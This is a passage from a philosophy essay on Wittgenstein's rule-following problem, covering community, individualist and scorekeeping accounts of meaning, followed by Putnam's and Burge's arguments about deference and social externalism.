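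A defender of the community view may think Wright concedes too much. Donna Summerfield argued in 1990 that every individual in a community can distinguish what seems right to them from what is right, because the others can correct them. She added that it is a mistake to imagine the community as one large person who also needs correcting. Her argument protects the ordinary notion of a mistake, but it doesn't help with the case Wright was asking about, in which everybody agrees.

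The difficulty with Wright's view is clearest for objects nobody has seen. People ordinarily think that an unseen stone on the floor of the Pacific already either is or isn't yellow. For that to be so, the meaning of "yellow" has to determine whether the word applies to the stone before any community has given a verdict, and Wright says that meaning can't do this.

### The regress of interpretations

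In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, John McDowell (1984) describes this loss as "a kind of idealism" and doubts that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. He thinks Wright and Kripke both mistook the paradox in section 201 of the *Investigations* for a discovery about meaning, and gave no weight to the next paragraph, where Wittgenstein traces the paradox to a misunderstanding.

The misunderstanding is the assumption that understanding a sign always involves interpreting it. If so, when a signpost's arm points right, turning right is correct only under an interpretation such as "go the way the arm points". But this interpretation is another sign, and someone could take it to mean "go from the tip of the arm towards the post", which would send the walker left. The walker would then also need the correct interpretation of the interpretation, and so on without end, just as Kripke's skeptic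 could reinterpret "count" as "quount".

Someone who keeps the assumption has two ways to end the regress, and McDowell thinks both are hopeless. One is to accept that nothing accords with the signpost or conflicts with it, because some interpretation fits whatever the walker does. This is the paradox, which McDowell thinks would make meaning an illusion. The other is to suppose that the walker has in mind an interpretation that can be taken in only one way and that fixes every future turn like an infallible machine. Wittgenstein mocks this idea at length. Kripke took the mockery as support for the paradox, while McDowell takes it as a reason to drop the assumption that made these look like the only choices.

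A person may be able to understand a sign without interpreting it. Wittgenstein describes an absent-minded man who hears the order "Right turn!", turns left, clutches his forehead, says "Oh! *right* turn", and turns right. Wittgenstein asks whether what struck the man was an interpretation. It seems more natural to say that he finally heard the order properly.

Wittgenstein's account of the signpost begins with training: a person is taught to react to it in a certain way, and now does so. An objector says that this explains only what causes the person to turn right, not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has also said that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, "a custom". McDowell reads the training as an initiation into that custom. Someone who has been through it turns right without reflection or reasons to offer, but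 the turn can still be correct because the custom includes correct and incorrect ways of going by the signpost.

The community matters to McDowell for a different reason than it does to Kripke. Kripke needs other people because he thinks nothing about the individual amounts to meaning something. McDowell needs a custom to explain how the individual's unreflective reaction can already be a case of following a rule.

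### The yellow flower

McDowell's complaint against Wright is easiest to follow in the case of an order. Wittgenstein imagines someone who is told "Bring me a yellow flower" and defends his choice by saying that the flower gave him a feeling of satisfaction. The person who gave the order can answer that she didn't ask for a flower that would give him that feeling. In McDowell's version, the messenger says he chose the flower because all the bystanders approved of it. She can similarly answer that she asked for a yellow flower, not one that would win everyone's approval.

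Wittgenstein insisted on the difference between "This is yellow" and "Most speakers of English would call this 'yellow'". Wright could agree and say that only the first calls the thing yellow. McDowell thinks this reply puts off the real question of whether Wright's picture leaves room for anyone to call a thing yellow at all. At its most basic level, the picture describes people who make sounds when they see certain objects, feel comfortable doing so, and mostly make the same sounds as their neighbors. By Wright's own account, nothing at that level is subject to a standard. If the neighbors frown when somebody makes a different sound, their frowns are more behavior of the same kind. The frowns might produce the *illusion* of being bound by a rule, but it is hard to see how they could produce a rule.

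Simon Blackburn had made a similar complaint about Wittgenstein himself. If one "wooden" person who makes noises doesn't express judgments, a crowd of them is "just more of whatever one of them is". McDowell agrees with the complaint but thinks it applies only to some of Wittgenstein's interpreters. He thinks the remedy is to refuse to describe the practice in terms that leave meaning out. When people explain what they are doing with color words, they eventually run out of reasons, but it doesn't follow that, at a deeper level, they are only making noises.

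McDowell can therefore say, as Wright couldn't, that a community that calls something yellow "goes right or wrong" according to whether the thing is yellow, which doesn't depend on anyone's verdict. Even the whole community can be wrong. The stone on the sea floor already has its color. But only people brought up in the practice can see what the word "yellow" requires, so, unlike the imagined machine, the pattern doesn't extend itself into new cases without any help from human nature.

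Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, takes seriously the objection that McDowell's view brings back a version of the platonism Wittgenstein was attacking. McDowell says that the pattern for "yellow" extends to objects nobody has examined. Asked how that is possible, he can only repeat, as a speaker of the language, that some of those objects are yellow. He would regard that as the right place to stop, and the demand for further explanation as the old mistake of looking for a foundation beneath the practice. He would explain what is wrong with asking what makes one pattern the right one, but he wouldn't answer the question. McGinn thinks McDowell misreads Wittgenstein, but she denies that the communitarian reading is the only alternative.

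It is also unclear why McDowell's custom has to be communal. He was aware of the suggestion that an individual's practice might do as well, and he answers that people who share a language can hear one another's meaning in their words. A fellow speaker hears someone say that the flower is yellow, while an outsider hears only noises or at best guesses at what lies behind them. McDowell describes such a community as bound together by "a capacity for a meeting of minds", and thinks that meaning is possible only because people have this capacity. But he is describing how speakers understand each other, and it would take a further argument to show that someone who had never understood another person could not have customs of their own. On that point, McDowell mostly warns readers to make sure they aren't secretly imagining a private interpretation.

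### Keeping score on one another

Malcolm and Wright both describe the community as having common ways of using words, against which an individual's use is right or wrong. Lars Hertzberg's essay *Language* suggests that this emphasis on common standards has hidden the simpler point that a speaker needs a *listener*.

Hertzberg considers a group of builders who give each other orders because otherwise nobody would know what to do next or when. If one of them stays behind after the others have left, he may go on mumbling orders to himself as he carries the blocks, perhaps from habit or to keep his spirits up. We can call these orders because of the orders he used to give and receive. But a man who has never dealt with anyone might make similar sounds while he builds. His sounds would coordinate nothing, and he could build just as well in silence. Hertzberg doubts there would be any reason to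 call them orders, even if an observer could predict from them what the man would do.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom bases a theory of meaning on the relation between a speaker and a listener. He compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on every other, and everything anyone says changes the score. A person's score consists of *commitments*, the claims they have taken responsibility for, and *entitlements*, the claims they have a right to make.

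Suppose Ann tells Ben that a piece of cloth is red. Ben now takes her to be committed to its being red, and also to its being colored, whether or not she has thought about that. If she then says that the same cloth is green all over, he will treat her as not entitled to say so while she stands by her first claim. He also has to decide whether she was entitled to the first claim. If he knows that she saw the cloth in daylight, he will probably think she was, and he may then repeat the claim to someone else and refer anyone who doubts it to her. If he knows that she saw it under a red lamp, he will treat her as committed to the claim but not entitled to it. For Brandom, the meaning of "The cloth is red" consists in connections like these, including what entitles someone to say it, what else it commits them to, and what it rules out.

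Like McDowell, Brandom doesn't try to build these norms out of mere noises and habits. His account starts with commitments and entitlements, which exist because people treat one another as having them. He disagrees with Wright about who does the treating. In what Brandom calls an *I-we* account, the community judges the individual, and its verdict decides what is correct. Brandom thinks such accounts speak of the community as if it were a person who could inspect a remark and approve of it. Only its members do this, and they may disagree, or give some people's opinions more weight than others'. An I-we account also leaves no difference between what everyone takes to be correct and what is correct.

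In his own *I-thou* account, there are only people keeping score on each other. Ann keeps a record of what Ben is committed and entitled to, and Ben keeps one for Ann. Neither record is official, and the community has no official record either. In the earlier example, a user says "archive" and means "delete for good". On an I-we account, the rest of the community would settle what that order calls for. On an I-thou account, the new assistant scores the order one way and the earlier helpers score it another, and the assistant's score has no special authority just because more people share it.

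Brandom uses the way people report each other's beliefs to explain how there can still be something to be right or wrong about. Suppose Ann is picking what she believes is wild parsley, and Ben recognizes it as hemlock. Ben can say "Ann believes that the plant is parsley", which records the claim as she would put it. He can also say "Ann believes *of a hemlock plant* that it is parsley", which combines her claim with his own view of what the plant is. Ann, if she trusts her own identification, can likewise say that Ben believes *of a parsley plant* that it is hemlock. They disagree about which of them is mistaken, but each distinguishes what the other takes to be true from what is true. Brandom thinks this distinction is all the participants need to share.

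In Brandom's account, a whole community can be wrong, because someone can say without contradiction that everyone believes a plant is parsley but it is actually hemlock. The community can also be wrong about what its own words commit it to, because those commitments may go beyond what anyone knows. People who called a coin "copper" before there were good thermometers were committed to its melting at around 1,085 °C, although none of them could have said so.

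But when Ben distinguishes what Ann believes from what is true, what he counts as true is what he himself believes. If everyone, including Ben, mistakes the plant for parsley, no one's score includes the mistake. Brandom can reply that people can be mistaken even if no scorekeeper records it. Each person's concepts already allow that all of them might be wrong about the plant, and whether they are wrong depends on the plant. This is a good reply, but it relies on the plant itself, and it is harder to see how scorekeeping alone could make what people mean depend on the plant. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom's account of objectivity succeeds in the end, and Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, called the doubt "understandable".

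## Practices that one person could have alone

Brandom thinks following a rule requires at least two scorekeepers, and Malcolm thinks it requires a people with a common way of life. Other philosophers think one person is enough. They agree that following a rule is a practice, as Wittgenstein says in section 202 of the *Investigations*, but they take a practice to be something a person does repeatedly, whether alone or with others.

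### Many occasions, not many people

In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argue that the German word *Praxis* in section 202 means practice as opposed to theory, as in "in theory and in practice", rather than a social practice. They have in mind the difference between looking at a score and singing it, whether alone or in a chorus. They say Wittgenstein stresses "the regularity, the multiple occasions of action", a phrase Malcolm quotes before attacking them. Wittgenstein does say, in section 199, that rule-following could not have happened only once.

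The British philosopher Colin McGinn reads Wittgenstein the same way in *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGinn thinks a word must be used more than once to have a meaning, but one person could make all of those uses. On his view, understanding a word is an ability to use it, and having an ability is a fact about an individual.

McGinn supports this with two thought experiments, which *Normativity and Community* quotes. In the first, God wants to create a being who follows rules. If the community view is right, God can't do this without creating other beings too, and McGinn can't see how creating them could make such a difference to the first being. In the second, everyone else dies while you are asleep. McGinn suggests that you could still wake up able to follow rules.

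Kusch replies that McGinn is only restating his position. Someone who thinks rule-following is a relation between people will say that God couldn't create a lone rule-follower, any more than he could create an only child with a brother. That is a fair answer to the first case. The second is harder to dismiss, but most communitarians can accept it, because they require only that a rule-follower has belonged to a community at some time, and the survivor has. The case is awkward mainly for Kusch, who requires current membership and so seems committed to saying that the survivor lost the ability to follow rules overnight.

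Repetition alone doesn't show that someone is following a rule, since a thrush repeats its phrases too. Baker and Hacker imagine a Crusoe who decorates his walls with a repeating pattern of one dash and three dots. When he notices that he has put four dots in a row, he is annoyed with himself, rubs one out, and compares the marks nearby with his original pattern. They think this behavior shows both that he is following a rule and what he counts as following it.

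### Going on without a rule in mind

The skeptic will ask which rule Crusoe is comparing his marks with. If he must first have grasped a rule that tells him how to go on, the earlier problem returns, because that rule can also be interpreted in more than one way.

Hannah Ginsborg's work suggests that a person can take a step in a series to be appropriate without first grasping a rule that the step obeys. Take a child who has learned to count by twos and says "42" after "40". She may not yet have any idea of adding two, and if someone asks why she said "42", she may insist that it is what comes next. On Ginsborg's view, the child takes her step to be appropriate to the steps before it, which makes her different from a parrot trained to produce the same sounds. She can do this without thinking about what other people would say.

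But a child who said "44" with the same conviction would also take her step to be appropriate. Ginsborg's proposal helps to explain how someone can try to get things right before they have a rule in mind, but it is not enough to explain how a person on their own could try and fail.

### Blackburn's parity argument

Communitarians say that other people supply what is missing. Blackburn questions this, because a community's record of sums is as finite as one person's. Its members may each have learned a different rule from the same lessons, and agreed so far only because no sum has come up on which their rules give different answers. Blackburn calls this a "thoroughly Goodmanned community", after the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who is known for inventing deviant predicates. If Jones couldn't point to a fact that showed he meant addition, Jones and his neighbors can't point to one that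 shows they aren't a community of this kind. The community is also no better placed than Jones to tell what is right from what merely seems right to it, as Wright had already argued.

Kripke never claimed that the community supplies the fact missing in the individual's case, but Blackburn thinks the communitarian still faces a dilemma. If the existence of a community is part of what makes it true that someone follows a rule, the skeptic's argument against the individual also applies to the community. If people simply regard each other as rule-followers, with no further fact to back this up, an individual can take the same attitude to himself. The members of a community, Blackburn writes, stand to each other "as the momentary time-slices of an individual do". On Tuesday, Jones can accept his Monday self as a fellow adder, just as Smith accepts Jones.

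Blackburn considers one way a group might have a standard that its members lack. In his example, an orchestra has no scores, and any melody on a single instrument is as good as any other, so nobody playing alone can play a wrong note. But if most of the players are sounding a C major chord and one of them plays a note that clashes with it, the others can criticize him. Judgments are different, because if everyone else suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be right.

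Blackburn also thinks Kripke dismissed the individual's dispositions too quickly. A glass is brittle, and we say it would break if it hit a rock near Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a person who would die before finishing an enormous sum may still be disposed to carry out each step, and they would reach a particular answer if they repeated the steps often enough. People are also disposed to withdraw some answers when they check them, which helps to distinguish a mistake from an odd rule. And someone with an odd rule may behave differently well before the odd case arises. Blackburn's example is a bricklayer whose foreman tells him to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1000 and then four, he may object at once, because he can't carry four bricks.

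Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions don't explain what it is to be *faithful* to a rule. He thinks they can still provide the standard for saying which function a person means, and a person has dispositions whether or not anyone else is around.

The parity argument challenges anyone who answers the skeptic by appealing to a community. They need to explain why Smith can do something for Jones that Jones can't do for himself by looking again. The argument doesn't prove that a solitary person can follow rules, because one could accept it and conclude that a community can't follow them either.

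### Checking your own work

The usual explanation is that Smith is independent of Jones. Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. If Jones misremembers his rule on Tuesday, he will judge Monday's work by the wrong rule without noticing.

Kusch replies to Blackburn by quoting Michael Esfeld, who says that two people who apply a rule differently can argue and put pressure on each other until they converge. A person's past self can't reply, so the person's present disposition "always has a privileged position". Kusch adds that his family can browbeat him or surprise him with a new argument, but he has no idea how to browbeat his earlier selves.

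This difference explains why a second person is usually the better check, but someone alone can still have some check. The newspaper comparison fits a person who has only memories to consult. Crusoe also has his original pattern, which is still on the wall and stays the same when his memory changes.

Meredith Williams, another communitarian, doubts that the wall example helps. Perhaps the four dots were the correct continuation, and what looks like annoyance is rebellion. Crusoe may have rubbed out the dot because he was abandoning the old pattern for a new one. Williams argues that nothing he does distinguishes correcting a mistake from changing the rule. But the skeptic can say the same about Smith, who may be introducing a new rule when he seems to be correcting Jones's sum, so if the argument shows that Crusoe isn't following a rule, it shows that Smith and Jones aren't either.

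A practice can also go wrong in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Blackburn discusses Wittgenstein's diarist, who writes down a sign whenever a certain sensation comes back. As long as he does nothing with the entries, it is hard to see what would count as a mistake. But if he uses them to predict his sensations, or to have more of the pleasant ones, "system soon enforces recognition of fallibility," as Blackburn writes. Some of his predictions will fail, and he can't go on thinking that whatever seems right to him is right.

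In *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, Azzouni (2009) suggests that the community looks indispensable partly because Kripke says little about what people use arithmetic for. Children, for example, learn to count by counting things. Azzouni accepts most of Kripke's case against dispositions but argues for a different skeptical solution, which keeps truth conditions and doesn't favor a community's standards over an individual's.

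A castaway can find evidence of his own counting mistakes by using his counts. If he counts out thirty coconuts, eats one a day and runs out on the twenty-eighth day, he has reason to think he miscounted, unless an animal took some. He can't tell from the shortage alone whether he made a slip or had been following some odd rule all along, but he couldn't tell from a neighbor's complaint either.

Communitarians answer that being disappointed is not the same as having made a mistake. Kusch discusses Grant Gillett's example of a boy who has grown up alone and marks his pots of dried fruit with a red dye. One day his color vision changes, so he thinks he has used up all the fruit, and then he finds that he hasn't. He may bleed an animal to see whether blood still looks the way it used to. Gillett thinks the boy could discover in this way that what seems right to him isn't right. Kusch objects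 that a boy who could reason from the color of blood to a fault in his own eyes must already have the concept of correctness, so he can't have acquired it from the episode.

This objection is strongest against people who have been alone since birth. Philosophers often discuss a story, which they credit to Michael Dummett, about a born Crusoe who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. Blackburn points out that this Crusoe can solve it on demand, perhaps only with the help of diagrams. It is natural to say that he has a technique, and he would have it whatever anyone else thought, just as a tree on his island would exist whatever anyone else thought. Norman Lillegard finds the story ludicrous because he can't see where such a person would get the idea that the cube *has* a solution. Kusch compares this Crusoe to ants that follow their own scent trails back to food. The trails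 guide the ants, but nobody thinks that ants have a notion of going wrong.

None of this counts against the idea that an adult who learned from other people what a mistake is can then follow a rule of their own. The castaway with the coconuts could easily be such an adult.

### Sharable but not shared

Baker and Hacker think that what a solitary person does can count as a language only if other people could learn the technique and then tell whether a given act uses it correctly. In a passage that Malcolm quotes, they say that a practice need not be shared but "must be sharable". Crusoe's wall pattern meets this condition, because anyone who landed on the island could learn to continue it.

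The condition excludes the kind of private language that Wittgenstein describes in section 243, whose words refer to what only the speaker can know. Hacker (2010), in *Robinson Crusoe Sails Again*, recalls that commentators lost interest for a while in solitary speakers like Crusoe once they saw that Wittgenstein meant a language whose sensation-words had no connection with how people *express* sensations in their behavior. Whether someone could have a language that nobody else could understand is a separate question from whether they could have one that nobody else happens to use.

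The same section begins with people who speak only in monologue and an explorer who translates what they say. Baker and Hacker take this as evidence that Wittgenstein allowed for solitary speakers. Malcolm replies that the people might be monks who gave up conversation after an ordinary upbringing. Wittgenstein doesn't say how they grew up, so the passage doesn't settle the matter.

Malcolm also complains that Baker and Hacker weakened Wittgenstein's claim that without agreement there would be no *language* to the claim that there would be no *shared* language. In *Malcolm on Language and Rules*, Baker and Hacker (1990) accept that a shared language requires agreement in definitions and judgments. But they deny that the concept of a language is so closely tied to the concept of a community that it couldn't apply to someone whose signs nobody shares. They say that their claim "has the merit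 of being a true thought", though they admit it is the less striking of the two.

Malcolm has a better objection, which is that people can share only what is already there. He says the marks of a person who has always been alone have no meaning apart from his making them, so a visitor would have nothing to learn. Crusoe's pattern is a reasonable counterexample. It depends on what Crusoe generally does, but not on any one of his attempts to copy it, so he can find an attempt defective. Malcolm wants a standard that is independent of the person altogether, but Baker and Hacker need only one that is independent of what the person does on a particular occasion, and that seems to be enough to make a mistake possible.

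### A compromise

Kloeg's *Community Rules* (2013) tries to reconcile the communitarian account of meaning with the view that a born Crusoe, who has never met anyone, can follow rules. Kloeg borrows from Stephen Davies the idea that the relevant community is the whole of humanity, which includes Crusoe. He then sets three conditions for following a rule: there must be stable patterns that the person can come to recognize, it must be possible to verify or falsify that the person has followed the rule, and the rule must be acceptable as a rule within the human community.

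Kloeg tests the conditions on a prisoner who secretly writes an exclamation mark in his diary on days when he sees a rat, and the prisoner meets them. Kloeg thinks the prisoner would fail if he instead wrote an "A" whenever he felt "the *Angst* of post-industrial man under late capitalism", because nobody could verify or falsify those entries. So the private language argument still excludes some practices, but it doesn't exclude a practice merely because the person is alone.

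Blackburn would probably want to know whether the prisoner *uses* the "A", for instance to predict when he will sleep badly. The third condition is more doubtful. Kloeg says that calculations done across the ocean set a standard for Crusoe's, although he has never heard of them. It is hard to see how they could, for much the same reason that McGinn couldn't see how creating other people would change the person who was there first. The first two conditions seem to matter most, and an individualist could accept both.

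### One person's standard

If the individualists are right, a person can use a word in a way that nobody else does and still use it correctly or incorrectly. To do this, the person has to use the word regularly, rather than just once, and be prepared to take back some of those uses.

A user who means "delete for good" by "archive" may find that some files she called archived are only hidden. If she then takes the remark back, she is correcting herself by the standard of her own usage, since the remark may well have been true by the dictionary definition.

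Many communitarians could agree that the user can follow a rule nobody else follows, since she learned from other people what it is to use a word wrongly. Kusch could not, because he thinks a person can follow a rule only as a current member of a group in which others follow the very same rule. His example is his own rule of going running in the morning. When relatives visit, or he is ill or hung over, he has to decide whether the rule still applies. If he decides alone, he is also deciding what the rule is, so he can never break it. But he can excuse himself from running because nothing else depends on his answer, whereas the user can't free space on her disk by deciding that the hidden files count as archived.

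## Deference to other speakers and to experts

People use many words that they couldn't define, and they use some of them wrongly. Listeners usually give the words their ordinary meanings anyway. A patient who says "I've caught a virus" may have a vague and partly false idea of what viruses are, but the doctor still takes the patient to be talking about viruses. Several philosophers think the doctor is right. They add that the patient is also *thinking* about viruses, and that this depends on how other people use the word.

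This thesis is independent of the rule-following argument. Kripke's skeptic asks how anybody could mean one thing by a word rather than another. *Deference* is a speaker's willingness to let other speakers or experts settle what a word means or applies to. Philosophers who write about it assume that some people mean something definite by "virus" and ask how everyone else comes to mean the same thing. Someone could think that a born Crusoe can follow rules and also that patients mean what their doctors mean, or could accept Kripke's skeptical solution and deny the claim about patients.

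### Elms and beeches

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet he argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he referred to elms when he said "elm", and that he would have been wrong if he had called a beech an elm. Nothing he knew about trees could explain this, because his idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech. His explanation was that he spoke the same language as people who could tell them apart.

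Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labor*. Anyone who wants to buy a gold ring needs the word "gold", but very few buyers need to know how to test a ring. They can rely on what Putnam calls "a special subclass of speakers", in a passage quoted in Cappelen and Deutsch's *Reference Without Deference*. Most members of the community know how to use the word but not how to recognize the metal, while the community as a whole knows both. Putnam compared some words to steamships, which need a crew, and thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone.

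Cappelen and Deutsch doubt that anyone in the community needs the specialist's skill. People could talk about COVID before anybody knew how to recognize every case of it. This is a fair correction to Putnam's account of the community, but his point about the individual still holds, since a person can talk about elms without being able to pick one out.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam was writing about what words refer to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, used a three-step story to argue that other people's usage also helps determine what a person *believes*.

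In the first step, a man has many beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He then comes to think that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

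The second step changes only the society around him. The man has the same body, aches and history, and he has heard and spoken the same sounds up to the moment he tells the doctor about his thigh. But in this society, doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Philosophers sometimes call this wider class "tharthritis".

In the third step, Burge interprets the imagined case as one where the man doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or anywhere else. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the idea of arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tharthritis, whereas in the original story he uses the same sentence to express a false belief about arthritis. The man is the same in both stories,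 so the difference in what he believes must come from other people. Burge adds that this difference would remain even if the man had died as soon as he spoke to the doctor, before anyone corrected him.

The story does not prove Burge's conclusion. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that Burge himself allowed for other interpretations of the story but thought they had serious drawbacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, most philosophers have come to agree with his general conclusion that a person's thoughts depend partly on things outside the person. Sorgiovanni has since used Wittgenstein's later work to make an argument with a similar structure.

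It is less clear how far the conclusion extends. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, imagines a researcher called Arthur who discovers arthritis in a community that has no word for it. Arthur understands the disease perfectly, and his belief that it is painful doesn't depend on what his neighbors say. The patient's belief may depend on his neighbors, but he understands arthritis badly, so the patient's case shows at most that people depend on their community for ideas they haven't fully grasped. This limits the argument, but it still covers many cases, because most people have only a rough grasp of most technical words and many ordinary ones.

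### A false belief about a word?

A natural reply is that Burge has misdescribed the patient's mistake. On this account, the patient correctly believes that he has a painful condition in his thigh that resembles the one in his joints, and his only mistake is thinking that English speakers call the thigh condition "arthritis".

Burge accepts that the patient has a false belief about the word, but denies that it is the patient's only false belief. He appeals to how people in this position respond to correction. When the doctor corrects him, the patient withdraws his opinion about his thigh. If he had only picked the wrong label, he could keep that opinion and say that the doctor had misunderstood him. Instead, he treats the doctor's correction, or a dictionary definition, as a check on his beliefs as well as on his choice of words.

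The reply also requires many ordinary reports to be false. The patient and the doctor seem to agree that arthritis is painful and to disagree about whether it can affect a thigh. If the patient has been thinking about tharthritis all along, they do neither. Donald Davidson accepted this and held that the patient changes what he means when he defers to the doctor. But when the patient asks what else could be wrong with his thigh, he seems to be admitting that he was wrong rather than changing what he means.

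### The orangutan drinker

Burge doesn't extend the same treatment to every mistake. Suppose an otherwise competent speaker thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, and says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. Burge says we would be reluctant to conclude that he believes he has been drinking apes. He believes he has been drinking juice, but he has the wrong word for it.

The speaker who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a drink belongs to the same community as the arthritis patient, and would presumably accept correction just as readily. So membership and willingness to be corrected, even together, aren't enough to give a person's words their shared meaning. The speaker must also have some grasp of what the word is for. The arthritis patient knows that arthritis is a painful disease that stiffens the joints, but the other speaker doesn't know that orangutans are animals.

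Many real mistakes fall between Burge's two examples. The user who says "archive" and means "delete for good" correctly believes that people archive files they have finished with and want out of the way. But she is wrong about the main point, whether anyone can get the files back. It would be strange to report that she wants her files kept in storage. Her case seems closer to the orangutan drinker's, even if she would be embarrassed and check a dictionary when someone told her what the word means.

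### Mistakes about one's own language

The philosopher Michael Dummett concluded that if a person can mean *arthritis* without knowing what arthritis is, their idiolect can't simply be the way they use words. Lassiter (2008), in *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, quotes his description of an idiolect as "a partial, and partly incorrect, theory" of what expressions mean in the common language. The common language exists independently of any one speaker, much as money or burial customs do, and the people who take part in it may be mistaken about it.

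On Dummett's view, the patient speaks English and has one of its words slightly wrong, rather than speaking a private variety of English in which thighs can have arthritis. This fits the way people talk about their own mistakes. Someone who has always thought "livid" meant red, and then looks it up, may well say "I've been using that word wrongly for years". If the word had meant red in that person's idiolect, they would have been using it correctly.

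Dummett's description fits people who are trying to speak the common language. It is less convincing for someone who knows what other people mean by a word and deliberately uses it differently. That person has stopped following the common language for that word, but doesn't hold a false theory of it.

### Willingness or membership?

Philosophers usually say that the patient means arthritis because he *defers* to people who understand the word. Cappelen and Deutsch maintain that neither Putnam nor Burge says this in the works that made the idea famous. They are right about Burge's second step, where he changes the conventional meaning of "arthritis" and doesn't say that the patient must have any particular attitude to experts. But when Burge answers the reply about a false belief, he uses the patient's readiness to be corrected as evidence of what the patient meant.

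Cappelen and Deutsch also distinguish two senses of "deference". A person can defer to doctors about a disease, by believing what they say about arthritis, or about a word, by wanting to refer to whatever doctors refer to by "arthritis". Almost everyone defers in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone defers in the second.

Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, finds that even deference about words comes in several strengths. The weakest is to belong to a community and not insist on a deviant usage when the evidence is clearly against it. A stronger kind is to intend one's word to mean whatever an expert means by it. Someone may also tend to revise their usage when they notice that it differs from other people's. Greenberg thinks the usual descriptions of cases like the arthritis patient's assume very little, often only that he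 belongs to the community and doesn't mean to depart from its conventions.

He calls deference "a red herring" because people can have thoughts involving an idea they only half understand without deferring to anyone. A philosophy student may work out that a promise creates an obligation which other obligations can override, without having heard the term "prima facie obligation" or knowing that the subject has experts. Isaac Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of series, although he was confused about what a limit is. Everyone else was confused too, so he had no expert to defer to. Someone who has unknowingly forgotten part of an idea they learned at school will see no need to consult anybody.

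Deference also doesn't give the speaker the understanding they lack. Suppose you can recognize jazz and I can't, but I am willing to let you correct me. I will still call the wrong music "jazz" when you are out of the room, or when you can't be bothered to argue. Greenberg uses this example against theories on which having an idea means being disposed to apply it correctly. Those theories can't explain why my willingness to be corrected counts as having the idea of jazz, since it doesn't give me your disposition.

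Membership in a linguistic community isn't enough by itself to make a person's beliefs depend on the community's usage, either. McKinsey imagines going to bed with a perfect understanding of arthritis. That evening, a society of rheumatologists votes to apply "arthritis" to every rheumatoid ailment, and everyone else stays up, hears the news on television and changes their usage. It would be absurd to say that McKinsey wakes up with different beliefs. He is still a member of the community, but he already had a definite idea of the disease, and a vote he never heard about can't change it.

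Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation* offers a way to combine what is right in both answers by distinguishing two kinds of individualism. *Ascriptional* individualism says that what I mean by a word doesn't depend on how others use it. *Methodological* individualism says only that other people's usage matters to what I mean if I take it to matter. Methodological individualism is compatible with Burge's verdict on the patient, because the patient does take medical usage to matter, even if he never explicitly intended to follow it. When he finds that his belief about his thigh conflicts with his belief that he and the doctor are both talking about arthritis, he gives up the belief about his thigh.

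Jackman's contrasting case is a person who insists on calling stools "chairs", knows that others don't, and says so to anyone who might be confused. It would be perverse to accuse this person of a false belief about stools. They mean something different by "chair" and aren't bound by the common usage, because they have openly given it up. Jackman thinks that most people, for most words, intend by default to be understood as others are, and that small differences in usage don't remove this intention. In the longer *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* (1996), Jackman adds that speakers think of their language as a shared practice that extends through time and that they can be wrong about. Because they already think of it this way, their words have standards that go beyond what they know.

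Jackman's account explains how the shared meaning of a word comes to bind someone who uses it, not how a person comes to have an idea in the first place. Greenberg's students and judges aren't counterexamples to this account, because although they can't intend to follow a usage they have never heard of, they also haven't used the relevant *word*. For ideas in general, Greenberg tentatively proposes that to have a thought involving an idea is, at least in part, to be responsible to the standards for that idea. People can become responsible to a standard in several ways, such as deferring, making a promise, taking part in an activity or belonging to a community.

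The proposal also helps with the orangutan drinker. Greenberg compares thinkers to chess players. Someone who sometimes breaks the rules of chess is still subject to them, but someone who moves the pieces at random may not be playing chess at all. A person needs some disposition to follow a standard before it makes sense to hold them to it. The arthritis patient has one, but the orangutan drinker, who uses "orangutan" for a drink, does not. Greenberg doesn't say how strong the disposition must be, and there is probably no general answer.

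### When the community is wrong

The community can still be wrong. Burge later imagined someone who understands the word "sofa" as well as anybody but comes to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that people are wrong to think of them as furniture for sitting on. Sawyer argues that this person hasn't misunderstood the word, because they can pick out sofas, know what others believe about them, and propose sensible tests. Their theory is false, but it is still about sofas. In a society where the things that look like sofas really are religious objects, and would collapse if anyone sat on them, someone with the same suspicions would have a true theory about something other than sofas.

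The sofa theorist doesn't defer to anyone about what sofas are. Jackman could still say that the theorist means to talk about the things other people call "sofas", since otherwise the theory wouldn't contradict what those people believe. On that reading, the theorist defers to other people about which things the word refers to, but disagrees with them about the nature of those things.

According to Sawyer, such cases work because the things a word refers to help determine which idea a person has. Burge accordingly wrote that social practices are "often not the final arbiter". Putnam had made a similar point about Archimedes, who may have called a piece of fool's gold by the Greek word for gold. In Putnam's view, Archimedes would have been wrong, even if no Greek of his time could have shown it.

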